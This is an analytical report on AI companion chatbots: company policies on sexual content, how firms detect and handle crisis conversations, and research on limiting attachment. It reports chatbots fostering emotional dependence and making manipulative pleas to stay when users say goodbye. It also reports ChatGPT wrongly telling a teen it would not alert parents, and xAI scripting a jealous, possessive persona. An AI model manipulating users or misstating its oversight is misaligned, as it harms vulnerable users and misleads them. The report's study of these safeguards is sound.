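Many people accept the principle behind Altman's argument, that a competent adult may choose lawful fiction without a company's approval. Bookshops, for example, sell erotic novels. Altman compared the plan to R-rated films and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He made exceptions for content that harms other people and for users in a mental-health crisis.

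ChatGPT's size makes the argument somewhat stronger. If a small bookshop refuses to stock erotica, its customers can go to another shop. But when a few unelected companies supply most of the chatbots people use, their refusals work more like a general rule.

The businessman Mark Cuban criticized the plan, predicting that parents would never trust OpenAI to keep their children out and would move them to other chatbots. Rogelberg (2025), in *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI*, quotes him asking Altman, "Why take the risk?" The 12% error rate, which became public five months later, suggests that Cuban was right about the age check. His prediction about parents remains untested because the mode never launched.

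The comparison with films is also imperfect. A film is the same for everyone, can be watched by a ratings board before release, and ends after a couple of hours, whereas an erotic chatbot tailors each scene to one person's tastes and has no natural end. OpenAI's employees worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and the loss of real relationships, all of which could harm adults as well as children.

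A defender of adult choice can reply that adults may also drink and gamble, which can be habit-forming too, and that such risks usually justify warnings and limits before a ban. That seems right as an objection to a legal ban on erotic chatbots, but it does not oblige any particular company to build one. If a company declines to sell erotica, adults can still buy it elsewhere as long as another seller offers it.

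### Microsoft, Anthropic and Google

Microsoft took roughly this view. A week after Altman's announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said simulated erotica was "just not a service we're going to provide" and that other companies would build it. He called the move towards sexual avatars "very dangerous". He had already argued that AI which imitates human behaviour too closely is harder to regulate and keep useful to people.

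In Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI boss Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman presents the refusal as the company's decision, not just his personal preference. Real Talk, a conversational mode of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, turns down flirting. But Suleyman has spoken warmly of AI companions with a lasting identity that could become real friends. Before joining Microsoft, he co-founded Inflection, whose chatbot Pi offered supportive personal conversation. He therefore objects much more to sex and simulated consciousness than to companionship.

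Microsoft probably lost little revenue by refusing, because it sells mostly to businesses and office workers. The refusal only partly protected the company, because it has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and the estate of Suzanne Adams sued both companies over her killing.

Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy prohibits erotic chats and other sexually explicit content, but not emotional conversation. The company's consumer terms require users to be adults. Under its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, the model can give emotional support to people who rely on it but should also help them find other support. Anthropic presents this as care for users' wellbeing, and it also suits a company that earns most of its money from businesses.

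Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 bars people from using its generative AI to make content for pornography or sexual gratification. Google had earlier refused to release LaMDA. Megan Garcia's complaint dates that refusal to 2021, three years before she sued. If that date is right, fear of companion lawsuits cannot have been the original reason, though Google may have feared for its reputation. Google nevertheless later licensed Character's technology and rehired LaMDA's creators.

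A rule against erotica does not prevent a model from acting like a romantic partner. In the *DelusionEval* tests, models from Google and Anthropic often expressed romantic interest when continuing conversations that had already turned romantic. A published policy is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a user who is already in love with it.

### Meta's two sets of users

Meta has restricted its chatbots for teenagers much more than for adults. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended companions, saying they will not replace people's friends but will "probably be additive", according to Social Media Today. Companions could also help Meta's advertising business by keeping people on its apps for longer, though this is an inference and not a reason Zuckerberg gave.

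In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which had allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistaken and removed them. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and the company continued to allow romantic role-play with adults.

Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations or discuss self-harm with teenagers, and would limit which characters teenagers could use. In January 2026, shortly before its trial in New Mexico, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls. In August, Judge Biedscheid ordered a ban on romantic chats with minors in New Mexico.

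Meta's lawyers had approved the rules, but Meta withdrew them after they became public. This suggests that public exposure changed Meta's policy when its internal assessment of legal risk had not. The later suspension is harder to interpret, because Meta was preparing parental controls and facing a trial at the same time.

### xAI's sexualised companions

xAI chose the opposite course. In July 2025 it launched two companions for paying users of Grok, one of them an anime girlfriend called Ani who responded to explicit commands, as Desmarais (2025), in *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend*, reported. xAI released them while OpenAI's chief executive was still expressing pride in having no "sex bot avatar".

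The best account of the reasons is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based on internal documents and more than half a dozen former employees. Musk wanted Grok to catch up with its rivals and promoted a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot, "user active seconds". xAI asked staff to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and disturbing material. Some teams had previously skipped such material so that Grok would not learn from it, but the rules had changed by the summer of 2025.

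xAI instructed its companion Ani in writing to expect the user's "undivided adoration" and to be extremely jealous and possessive. Other companions were instructed to leave users wanting more and to revive stalled conversations. OpenAI has blamed its sycophantic update on an accident of training. xAI would find it hard to give that explanation for jealousy that its own staff wrote into a persona, and a plaintiff could present those instructions to a jury as a deliberate design.

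Musk's public defence resembled Altman's. In March 2026 he said that anything allowed in an R-rated film was allowed in Grok's image generator, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. But xAI did much less than OpenAI to find out who was an adult. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* found that Grok's website did not check ages, while the mobile app only asked users their age. Users who said they were under 18 got a restricted version. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) rated Grok and its companions unsafe for teenagers.

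xAI has retreated on images. That same month, after users had flooded X with sexualised pictures of real women and children, it blocked Grok's account there from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app after the announcement. The restrictions did not cover conversations with Ani.

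Sexual content had apparently become central to Grok. In June 2026 Herald Business, citing The Information, reported that two former employees said adult material, including role-play chats, made up more than half of Grok's traffic. Some engineers had left after managers assigned them to develop Ani. The former employees may not know the current figures, but if they are roughly right, xAI would lose far more by removing sexual content than OpenAI did by shelving adult mode.

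Bad publicity may have helped Grok at first. Its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January 2026, at the height of the scandal over images, were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Downloads do not show whether people stayed or paid, and new features could account for some of the rise. Still, a company that measures success by how many users it has and how long they spend on the product would have had little reason to stop.

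Two Democratic attorneys general later sued Musk's companies, on 23 November 2026, arguing that they had avoided safeguards when they designed Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that the suits also accuse xAI of building its "spicy mode" to produce nudity. On 1 December New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. It alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). All three suits centre on images, so they put less direct pressure on xAI to change its companions.

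### Do personal agents bring attachment back?

In 2026, OpenAI launched a personal agent called Dots, and Meta launched one called Muse. Both assistants carry out tasks for a user over days or weeks, and neither company sells its agent as a partner. Fortune reported in December that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's connected accounts, sometimes without being asked.

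People could still become attached to an agent much as they do to a companion. To be useful, it has to remember a lot about its user, and an agent that can act unprompted may also start conversations. Someone who asks it to arrange a funeral or answer a former spouse's email will tell it things that few friends know. California's companion law could cover such an agent regardless of how its maker describes it.

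There is no good evidence yet on how often people become attached to these agents. Many people may see them as tools, like a calendar. OpenAI could find out by using its existing measure of emotional reliance to compare Dots users with similar people who use only ChatGPT. If emotional reliance were more common among Dots users, OpenAI would have brought back one of the dangers it said it wanted to study before releasing adult mode.

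OpenAI did address this danger for younger users. The teen version of ChatGPT, launched in August 2026, is not allowed to suggest that it is conscious or has personal feelings for the user. This shows that such limits are technically possible, which could help an adult plaintiff who has to argue that a safer design was practical. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls the teen version an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful to adults and chooses not to. That goes too far, because a limit that is right for a 14-year-old can be needlessly restrictive for a 40-year-old.

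### Was it really fear of liability?

A shift towards business customers is the most serious rival explanation for OpenAI's retreat. Within days of shelving adult mode, the company closed Sora and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT. Neither of those decisions had much to do with emotional intimacy, so fear of companion lawsuits cannot explain all three. Axios thought OpenAI was preparing for a sale of shares and concentrating on products with clearer revenue. The legal scholar Gus Hurwitz told Axios he saw the decision first as "simply a pure business decision".

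Hurwitz also said that this was a bad time to frighten investors with legal or political uncertainty, which makes legal risk part of the business decision. At the time, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Next Web reported that OpenAI listed those suits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors the same week it shelved the mode. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits were the deciding factor, but the investors who objected would have had them in mind.

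Limited computing power is a weaker explanation. Sora used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue, but adult mode would have begun with text, which takes much less computing power to generate than video. Erotic chat could still have been expensive if it attracted very heavy users who paid a flat monthly fee, as happened at Character.AI. OpenAI's engineers were probably scarcer than its computing power, since they had to retrain the models, build the filters and improve the age check for a product that investors thought would earn little.

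The companies' ethical views are harder to assess, because in most of these cases they matched the companies' commercial interests. Suleyman's opposition to erotica seems sincere, but it also suited a company that sells business software. OpenAI is a better test because its advisers raised an ethical objection in January, when the company still wanted the product. OpenAI continued, then stopped two months later, with the technical problems unsolved and investors unconvinced. Ethical objections may have added to the pressure, but they were not enough on their own.

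Legal risk seems to have stopped companies mainly where the intimate product was worth little to them. OpenAI and xAI operated under the same American laws, and both had far larger businesses to protect. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT for other things, and OpenAI could drop erotica before anyone had paid for it. xAI was trying to catch up, and according to its former employees, most of Grok's traffic already depended on sexual content. xAI's parent company warned investors about the risk but kept the product on sale.

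## How do companies detect and handle dangerous conversations?

Companies use several controls in sequence. They try to establish the user's age, instruct and train the model to respond carefully, and scan conversations with a safety classifier, a separate model that scores messages for danger. They may then switch to a different model, show a helpline, or alert a parent or friend. These controls work best when a user describes a crisis plainly and less well in role-play and long conversations, which make up much of companion use. Because few users are at risk at any one time, even a good classifier flags many more people who are not at risk than people who are. When independent testers tried ChatGPT's teen mode in 2026, more than a dozen new accounts produced no alert to a parent, though OpenAI disputes the test.

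Suppose a 15-year-old chats for an hour about a break-up, then writes, "Everyone would be better off without me."

### Working out the user's age

The first control, age assurance, starts before the conversation. The cheapest method is to ask users their age. Anthropic requires people who sign up for Claude's app to affirm that they are at least 18. If someone later mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. In late 2025 the company was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. Asking adds little inconvenience for users, but a child can give a false answer.

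In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages with a model that uses account details and behavior, including the general topics a person discusses and the times of day they use ChatGPT. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to teen mode. An adult can reverse a mistake by sending an identity document or a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who resented having to provide more personal information because the software had misjudged their age.

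Mistaking minors for adults is more dangerous than the reverse. An earlier version of the software made this mistake with about 12% of minors. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 risk assessment from the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of Common Sense Media, describes a test of the released system. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. They discussed puberty, summer camp and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to teen mode.

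A week may be too short for software that relies on patterns of use, and a few accounts are not enough to estimate an error rate. But a user's own statement of age is about the clearest signal possible. Apparently the chat model responded to it, but the system that assigns accounts did not. A parent who saw ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old might reasonably assume that the teen protections were on. If our 15-year-old had registered as an adult, the remaining controls might well treat them as one.

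### The operator's instructions

The model receives the user's message together with the operator's standing instructions, which define the persona and can include how to respond to distress. Anthropic publishes the instructions for Claude's app, which include guidance on sensitive conversations.

Instructions are useful partly because a company can change them within hours, without retraining the model. In its system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the app's instructions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models,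 but the app's safety instructions improved its replies, including in longer conversations.

This kind of fix protects only the app that contains it. A start-up that builds a companion on the same model writes its own instructions, which may omit the safety guidance or specify a persona that conflicts with it.

Models also follow their instructions unevenly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers or encourage emotional dependence. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT before and after teen mode launched in August, sending the same 168 prompts about relationships and growing up from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in both rounds, but most of its other replies barely changed. Both times, when a tester mentioned having friends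 who worried about the tester's chatbot use, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me".

The testers also found that ChatGPT reliably suggested telling a trusted adult when they described a threat from another person, such as a stranger online. It rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

### The model's trained response

The model then writes a reply, drawing on training that rewarded appropriate answers to people in distress. Anthropic has published unusually detailed scores for this stage. The table shows how often three of its 2025 models responded appropriately to messages about suicide and self-harm:

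| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a troubled real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models look almost equally safe in single-message tests, but their scores differ by 30 points or more in the longer tests. A company that tested only single messages would have missed most of that difference. The 15-year-old's message came after an hour of chat, so the second and third rows are more relevant.

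In the third test, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button and had the newer model continue them from the middle. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, sometimes badly, and a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have written. The test therefore measures how well the model recovers from earlier bad replies, not how often conversations go wrong. Anthropic ran all three tests without the app's instructions, so the models may have done better in the app. Anthropic also graded its own models, and newer ones have since replaced them.

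The same method gave much lower scores for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of older conversations and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Many of the conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic had not selected them for bad replies. The company attributes the difference to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku to push back more, and users sometimes found this excessive in testing.

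Transluce, an independent research organisation, tested many more models. In August 2026 it reported on over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants, the oldest from May 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had given it anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulated users more realistic. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but some still struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. This problem is more serious for a companion, which plays a role all the time, than for an assistant, which does so only occasionally.

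According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger emerges from the context rather than an explicit request, and it applies limits for under-18s more consistently. But Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* notes that OpenAI has admitted its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

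### The safety classifier

A safety classifier is a separate model that scores text for risk, and the software acts if the score is above a threshold. Scoring the user's messages helps the company find people in danger, and scoring the companion model's replies can stop a harmful message before the user sees it. Because the classifier doesn't play a persona, it can flag danger even when the companion model is absorbed in playing one.

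Anthropic's classifier scans active conversations in Claude's app and flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fictional scenarios about suicide and self-harm. Flagging fiction should help with the weakness Transluce found in role-play, but it also means flagging novelists who are writing about these subjects.

Classifiers have trouble with indirect language. Someone might write "I feel calm about it now" after a job interview or after deciding to die, and a classifier that processes one message at a time cannot distinguish the two cases. Analyzing the whole conversation helps, but it takes more computing and intrudes further on the user's privacy.

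Heavy use also produces more false alarms. If a harmless message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the classifier, and a user sends 500 such messages in a week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. This assumes that messages are independent, which is not quite true, but it shows how a small error rate per message can become a large one per person.

### Why most alarms are false

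Suppose an app has 1,000,000 users and 1,500 of them, or 0.15%, are at risk. This matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of potential suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A classifier that detects 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 1,350 people at risk, miss 150, and wrongly flag 9,985 others. Only about 12% of the 11,335 people flagged would be at risk.

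The company can change the balance by moving the threshold. The other two settings in this table are equally hypothetical:

| Threshold | Detection and false-alarm rates | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flagged users who are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% and 0.1% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |
| Middle | 90% and 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Loose | 98% and 5% | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 3% |

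The middle setting finds 300 more people than the strict one, with about 30 false alarms for each additional person found. The loose setting finds another 120, with about 333 false alarms for each. No setting avoids both intrusion and missed cases, and only a better classifier can reduce both at once.

The right threshold depends on what the company does with a flag. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is at risk, B the benefit of intervening if they are, and H the harm of intervening if they are not. Intervening is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H/(B + H). Showing a helpline to someone who doesn't need it does very little harm. If the benefit is 100 times the harm, the company should show it whenever p is above about 1%, and even the loose setting exceeds that threshold on average. If the harm of an unnecessary police visit were as large as the benefit of a necessary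 one, the company would need p to be above 50% before sending the police.

Human review can remove many of the false alarms, but companies can afford only so much of it. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the middle setting would flag about 13.6 million people a week. Checking each person for five minutes would take more than a million hours a week, or the work of about 28,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes the team that reviews alerts for adults as small, so people can check only a tiny share of worrying conversations, and software has to do most of the work.

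### Switching to another model

The software may also send a message flagged as sensitive to a model that the company considers more careful, often one that writes out its reasoning before it replies. OpenAI introduced such routing in ChatGPT in September 2025, and some users who were attached to GPT-4o objected when another model took over mid-conversation.

Which model is more careful can depend on the subject. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 compares "thinking" models, which reason first, with "instant" ones. The table shows the percentage of replies that broke none of OpenAI's rules, as graded by other AI models:

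| Subject of test | GPT-5 thinking | GPT-5 instant, August 2025 | GPT-5 instant, October 2025 | GPT-5.1 thinking | GPT-5.1 instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to self-harm | 95.9 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| Mental health | 46.6 | 25.1 | 94.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 81.2 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 78.5 | 94.5 |

The thinking model was safer than the August version of GPT-5 instant on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, so sending it every sensitive conversation would have made sense. By October, OpenAI had retrained the instant model, which then did far better than the thinking model on mental health and emotional reliance but still worse on self-harm. Continuing to send every sensitive conversation to the thinking model would have made some replies worse. With GPT-5.1, the instant model improved slightly on self-harm but got worse on the other two subjects, so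 a company needs to repeat these tests with each release. OpenAI added the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests only with the October update.

Rerouting is harder for a companion app. An abrupt change of voice may feel like rejection to someone who has just confided in a character, and that could make things worse. The app could keep the persona and change only the model behind it, but the persona may be part of the problem.

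### Crisis resources

Companies most often respond by pointing the user to help. If Anthropic's classifier flags a conversation, the Claude app shows a banner with ways to chat with a trained professional or call a helpline. The company ThroughLine supplies the contacts, which cover more than 170 countries. The banner is part of the app, so it can appear even if the model's reply is poor.

Chatbots have become better at referring people in obvious danger to help. However, when Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, all four failed to recognise some mental-health conditions that affect young people, despite recent improvements on explicit self-harm. Common Sense Media credits Claude with showing crisis resources when users signal a serious emergency, but advises teenagers not to rely on it for emotional support.

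The Youth AI Safety Institute measured referrals in more detail. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent these to ChatGPT from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch of teen mode:

| The reply included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
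| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for depression. The institute had set a 95% passing mark for the most serious harms, and ChatGPT missed it on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders.

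Teen mode may not have caused the decline, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. A reply without a hotline is also not always a bad one. The institute's clinical reviewers judged many of the later replies sound and some better than before. In one conversation about an eating disorder, ChatGPT recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the user to tell her mother and see a doctor.

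More worryingly, ChatGPT largely stopped asking questions after the launch. Nearly every reply to a serious prompt had contained one before, often to check whether the user was safe at that moment, but only 13% did afterwards. Without the user's answer to such a question, neither the model nor a classifier can easily tell an old sadness from an emergency.

Too many referrals can also be a problem. ChatGPT offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, though none of the prompts needed them. A teenager who sees the same notice every day may stop reading it. Other product features can also disrupt a conversation about a crisis. While one tester was describing four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT asked them to choose which of two replies they preferred.

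Break reminders are a milder intervention. OpenAI reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder paused or ended the conversation within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The figure means little without a comparison, since many chats end within five minutes anyway. The institute's testers saw only two reminders in almost 2,000 prompts, and none in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

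### Human review and alerts

If our 15-year-old had a teen account, OpenAI might also tell a parent. The parent and teenager must first agree to link their accounts (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI employees review each flagged conversation before contacting the parent, and they aim to do so within an hour of the message (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*). The alerts first covered suicide and self-harm, and in 2026 OpenAI added violent threats and eating disorders. Meta announced alerts about self-harm that July (Constantin, 2026, *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*).

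OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can nominate another adult to receive an alert about them. The nominee must accept within a week. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message.

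Less is public about when companies call emergency services. Before it introduced age prediction, OpenAI planned to alert law enforcement about teenagers in rare emergencies, according to Windows Report's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Anthropic's crisis protocol mentions internal procedures for assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is in reports from users and third parties. Companies have good reason to contact emergency services sparingly, because they often do not know where a user is and a police visit can frighten or endanger someone in distress.

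The Youth AI Safety Institute tested what triggers an alert to a parent. It created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and had testers play four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none triggered an alert, even though all included explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

The institute's longer tests triggered four alerts. Before the launch of teen mode, the institute sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks, and the psychiatrists judged that 541 of them warranted crisis resources. The linked parent got two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. After the launch, 450 prompts from another account triggered two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the relevant subject.

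OpenAI replied that alerts begin working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The institute found that some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark and others had not, but none had produced an alert. OpenAI has since mentioned the delay on its help page.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of troubling history rather than the severity of a single disclosure. This is plausible, and it would mean that a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework might trigger no alert during a severe crisis. But the evidence is weak because the accounts differed in other ways. The new accounts were free, while at least some of those that produced alerts were paid, and the accounts that produced alerts had also sent far more messages. A better test would link every account a day in advance and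 then vary the history and the severity separately.

The institute also tested mental-health apps designed for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so their operators can tolerate many more false alarms.

Alerts to parents help only families that link their accounts. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. The Youth AI Safety Institute also points to social media, where it argues that most families got little benefit from parental controls because they found them confusing or never turned them on. If, for example, 20% of teenagers had linked accounts and the system caught 90% of crises among them, parents would hear about 18% of all crises. An alert can also make things worse if the parent is part of the danger, as with one of the institute's fictional teenagers, who lived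 with an abusive father. Letting teenagers choose a trusted contact would avoid this, but OpenAI offers that feature only to adults.

### The legal risk of knowing

A company that flags a dangerous conversation and does nothing has created evidence that it knew of the danger. In a negligence case, a dated internal risk score is strong proof that the company could have foreseen the harm. The parents in Raine v. OpenAI make this kind of allegation.

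Even a careful company could easily end up in this position. In the false-alarm example, suppose the company can afford to review only the 1,000 highest scores among its 11,335 flagged users. If one of the other 10,335 dies, its records will contain a warning that nobody read. The company can explain that nearly nine in ten flagged users were not at risk, but the jury will be thinking about the user who died.

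A company that doesn't monitor conversations gives up its best chance of preventing a death, and ignorance no longer offers much legal protection. State laws now require companion operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and since competitors run classifiers, a family could argue that any reasonable company would. Companies have a stronger incentive not to find out users' ages, because California's stricter duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. It is unsettled whether a company "knows" this when its chatbot has acknowledged that a user is 13 but the account remains in adult mode, though the transcript would be hard to explain in court.

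A company that promises to act also takes on a legal risk. In general, American law allows a claim against someone who volunteers to protect another person, does it carelessly, and causes harm because people relied on the promise. A mother who stopped checking her son's phone because she expected an alert might have such a claim if no alert came. The Youth AI Safety Institute fears that teen mode gives parents false confidence, which is both a safety problem and a legal one for OpenAI. Clearly describing the limits of the alerts would reduce both problems.

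Since the 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, California therapists have had a duty to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A chatbot company has no professional relationship with its users, and OpenAI argues in the Florida State University case that it had no duty to warn anyone. But a company that has people review violent threats will find it harder to argue that it only supplies software.

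A company's best defence now is probably to decide in advance how to respond to each level of risk, follow those rules consistently, and record its reasons. Legislators could also protect companies that follow an approved protocol, so that looking for danger would not increase their liability. That would encourage detection, but it would also weaken the claims of families when a protocol fails to prevent harm.

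### Privacy

Many people confide in a chatbot because they believe nobody else is listening. The main privacy objection to scanning is that the company examines everyone's most intimate messages to find the few people at risk. In the million-user example, 99.85% of the people scanned are not at risk, and nearly 10,000 of them could be flagged by mistake and have a stranger read their conversation. People who know about the scanning may also say less, including some of those it is supposed to help.

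The companies say that software does most of the reading of users' chats and that alerts reveal little. OpenAI tells a trusted contact only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, without sharing chat details or transcripts. Adults can choose whether to use the trusted contact feature, but ChatGPT still looks for signs of distress when it is off.

This addresses concerns about what friends and parents learn, but not about what the company keeps. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations unless the teenager or a parent opts out. Settings for personalised advertising were also on by default in its new teen accounts, although the testers saw no ads. Stored safety data can also reach people users didn't expect to see it. When Character.AI went bankrupt, state attorneys general worried about its records, including the risk scores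 it had given to users. A company could ease these fears by using such scores only for safety and deleting them after a fixed period, but that would make it harder to notice someone getting worse over several months.

Protecting the user's privacy also makes the alerts less useful. The emails the institute's testers received did not include the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether it had happened an hour or a day earlier. The institute wants OpenAI to add the time and more detail. Adding the time seems an easy improvement, since it reveals almost nothing about what the teenager wrote. Quoting the conversation is harder to justify, especially if the alert might be false.

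Users at least need to know who might see what they write. In one test, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents, even though the tester was using a linked account with alerts turned on. OpenAI handles this better for adults with a trusted contact, because ChatGPT warns the user before the contact is notified.

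## Does making a chatbot less intimate protect people?

Making a chatbot less intimate probably leaves people less attached to it, but no trial has yet shown that it leaves them healthier. In the most direct test, with 2,028 British adults, a warm chatbot produced more attachment than a cold one but made no difference to wellbeing after four weeks. Companions also seem to ease loneliness for a while, so removing warmth could take away that relief. The change can also distress users who are already attached, as it did many Replika users in 2023 and some GPT-4o users in 2026. People may therefore blame a company both for encouraging attachment and for ending it.

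### Ways to limit attachment

A safety classifier can catch dangerous messages, but users become attached mostly through friendly ones. To limit attachment, a company has to change how its chatbot behaves in ordinary conversation.

The simplest rule is that the chatbot must not claim to be human, to have feelings or to love the user. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of 582 posts about mental health by Replika users. Some users treated the chatbot as if it had needs they had to meet, occasionally before their own. A chatbot that never claims to be lonely gives its users less reason to feel responsible for it. The posts show that this kind of dependence occurs, but not how common it is.

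A company can also forbid exclusive bonds, so that the chatbot encourages the user's other relationships and never acts jealous. xAI's written instructions for Ani, by contrast, called for jealousy. Other limits apply more to the app than to the character. The app can suggest breaks, cap daily use, store less about the user between conversations, or let people leave without pleading with them to stay.

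Lastly, the developer can train the model to discourage emotional reliance by rewarding replies that support the user's independence. OpenAI listed reduced unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

Some of these limits take away much more than others. Users who are trying to leave lose nothing when the chatbot stops pleading with them to stay. But reducing its memory makes the product worse at many useful things, including remembering that someone was in crisis last week.

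### When the user says goodbye

Pleas to stay are easier to study than most of these behaviours because they come at a definite moment, when the user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found that people said goodbye in about 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users were the most likely to give an app the chance to ask them to stay.

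The researchers then tested six apps, using an AI model to play the user. In 200 conversations per app, the model exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The chatbot's reply to the goodbye was manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The overall figure of 37% excludes Flourish, which never sent a manipulative reply. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so it had less to gain from keeping people in the app. Its results show that a companion app can work without manipulating users who say goodbye, but one app is not enough to show that the business model explains the difference.

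To find out whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table gives averages for what happened next:

| Chatbot's reply | Extra messages sent | Extra seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 3.60 | 98 |
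| Acts out restraining the user | 1.59 | 63 |
| Presses the user to respond | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Implies that leaving hurts it | 0.93 | 42 |

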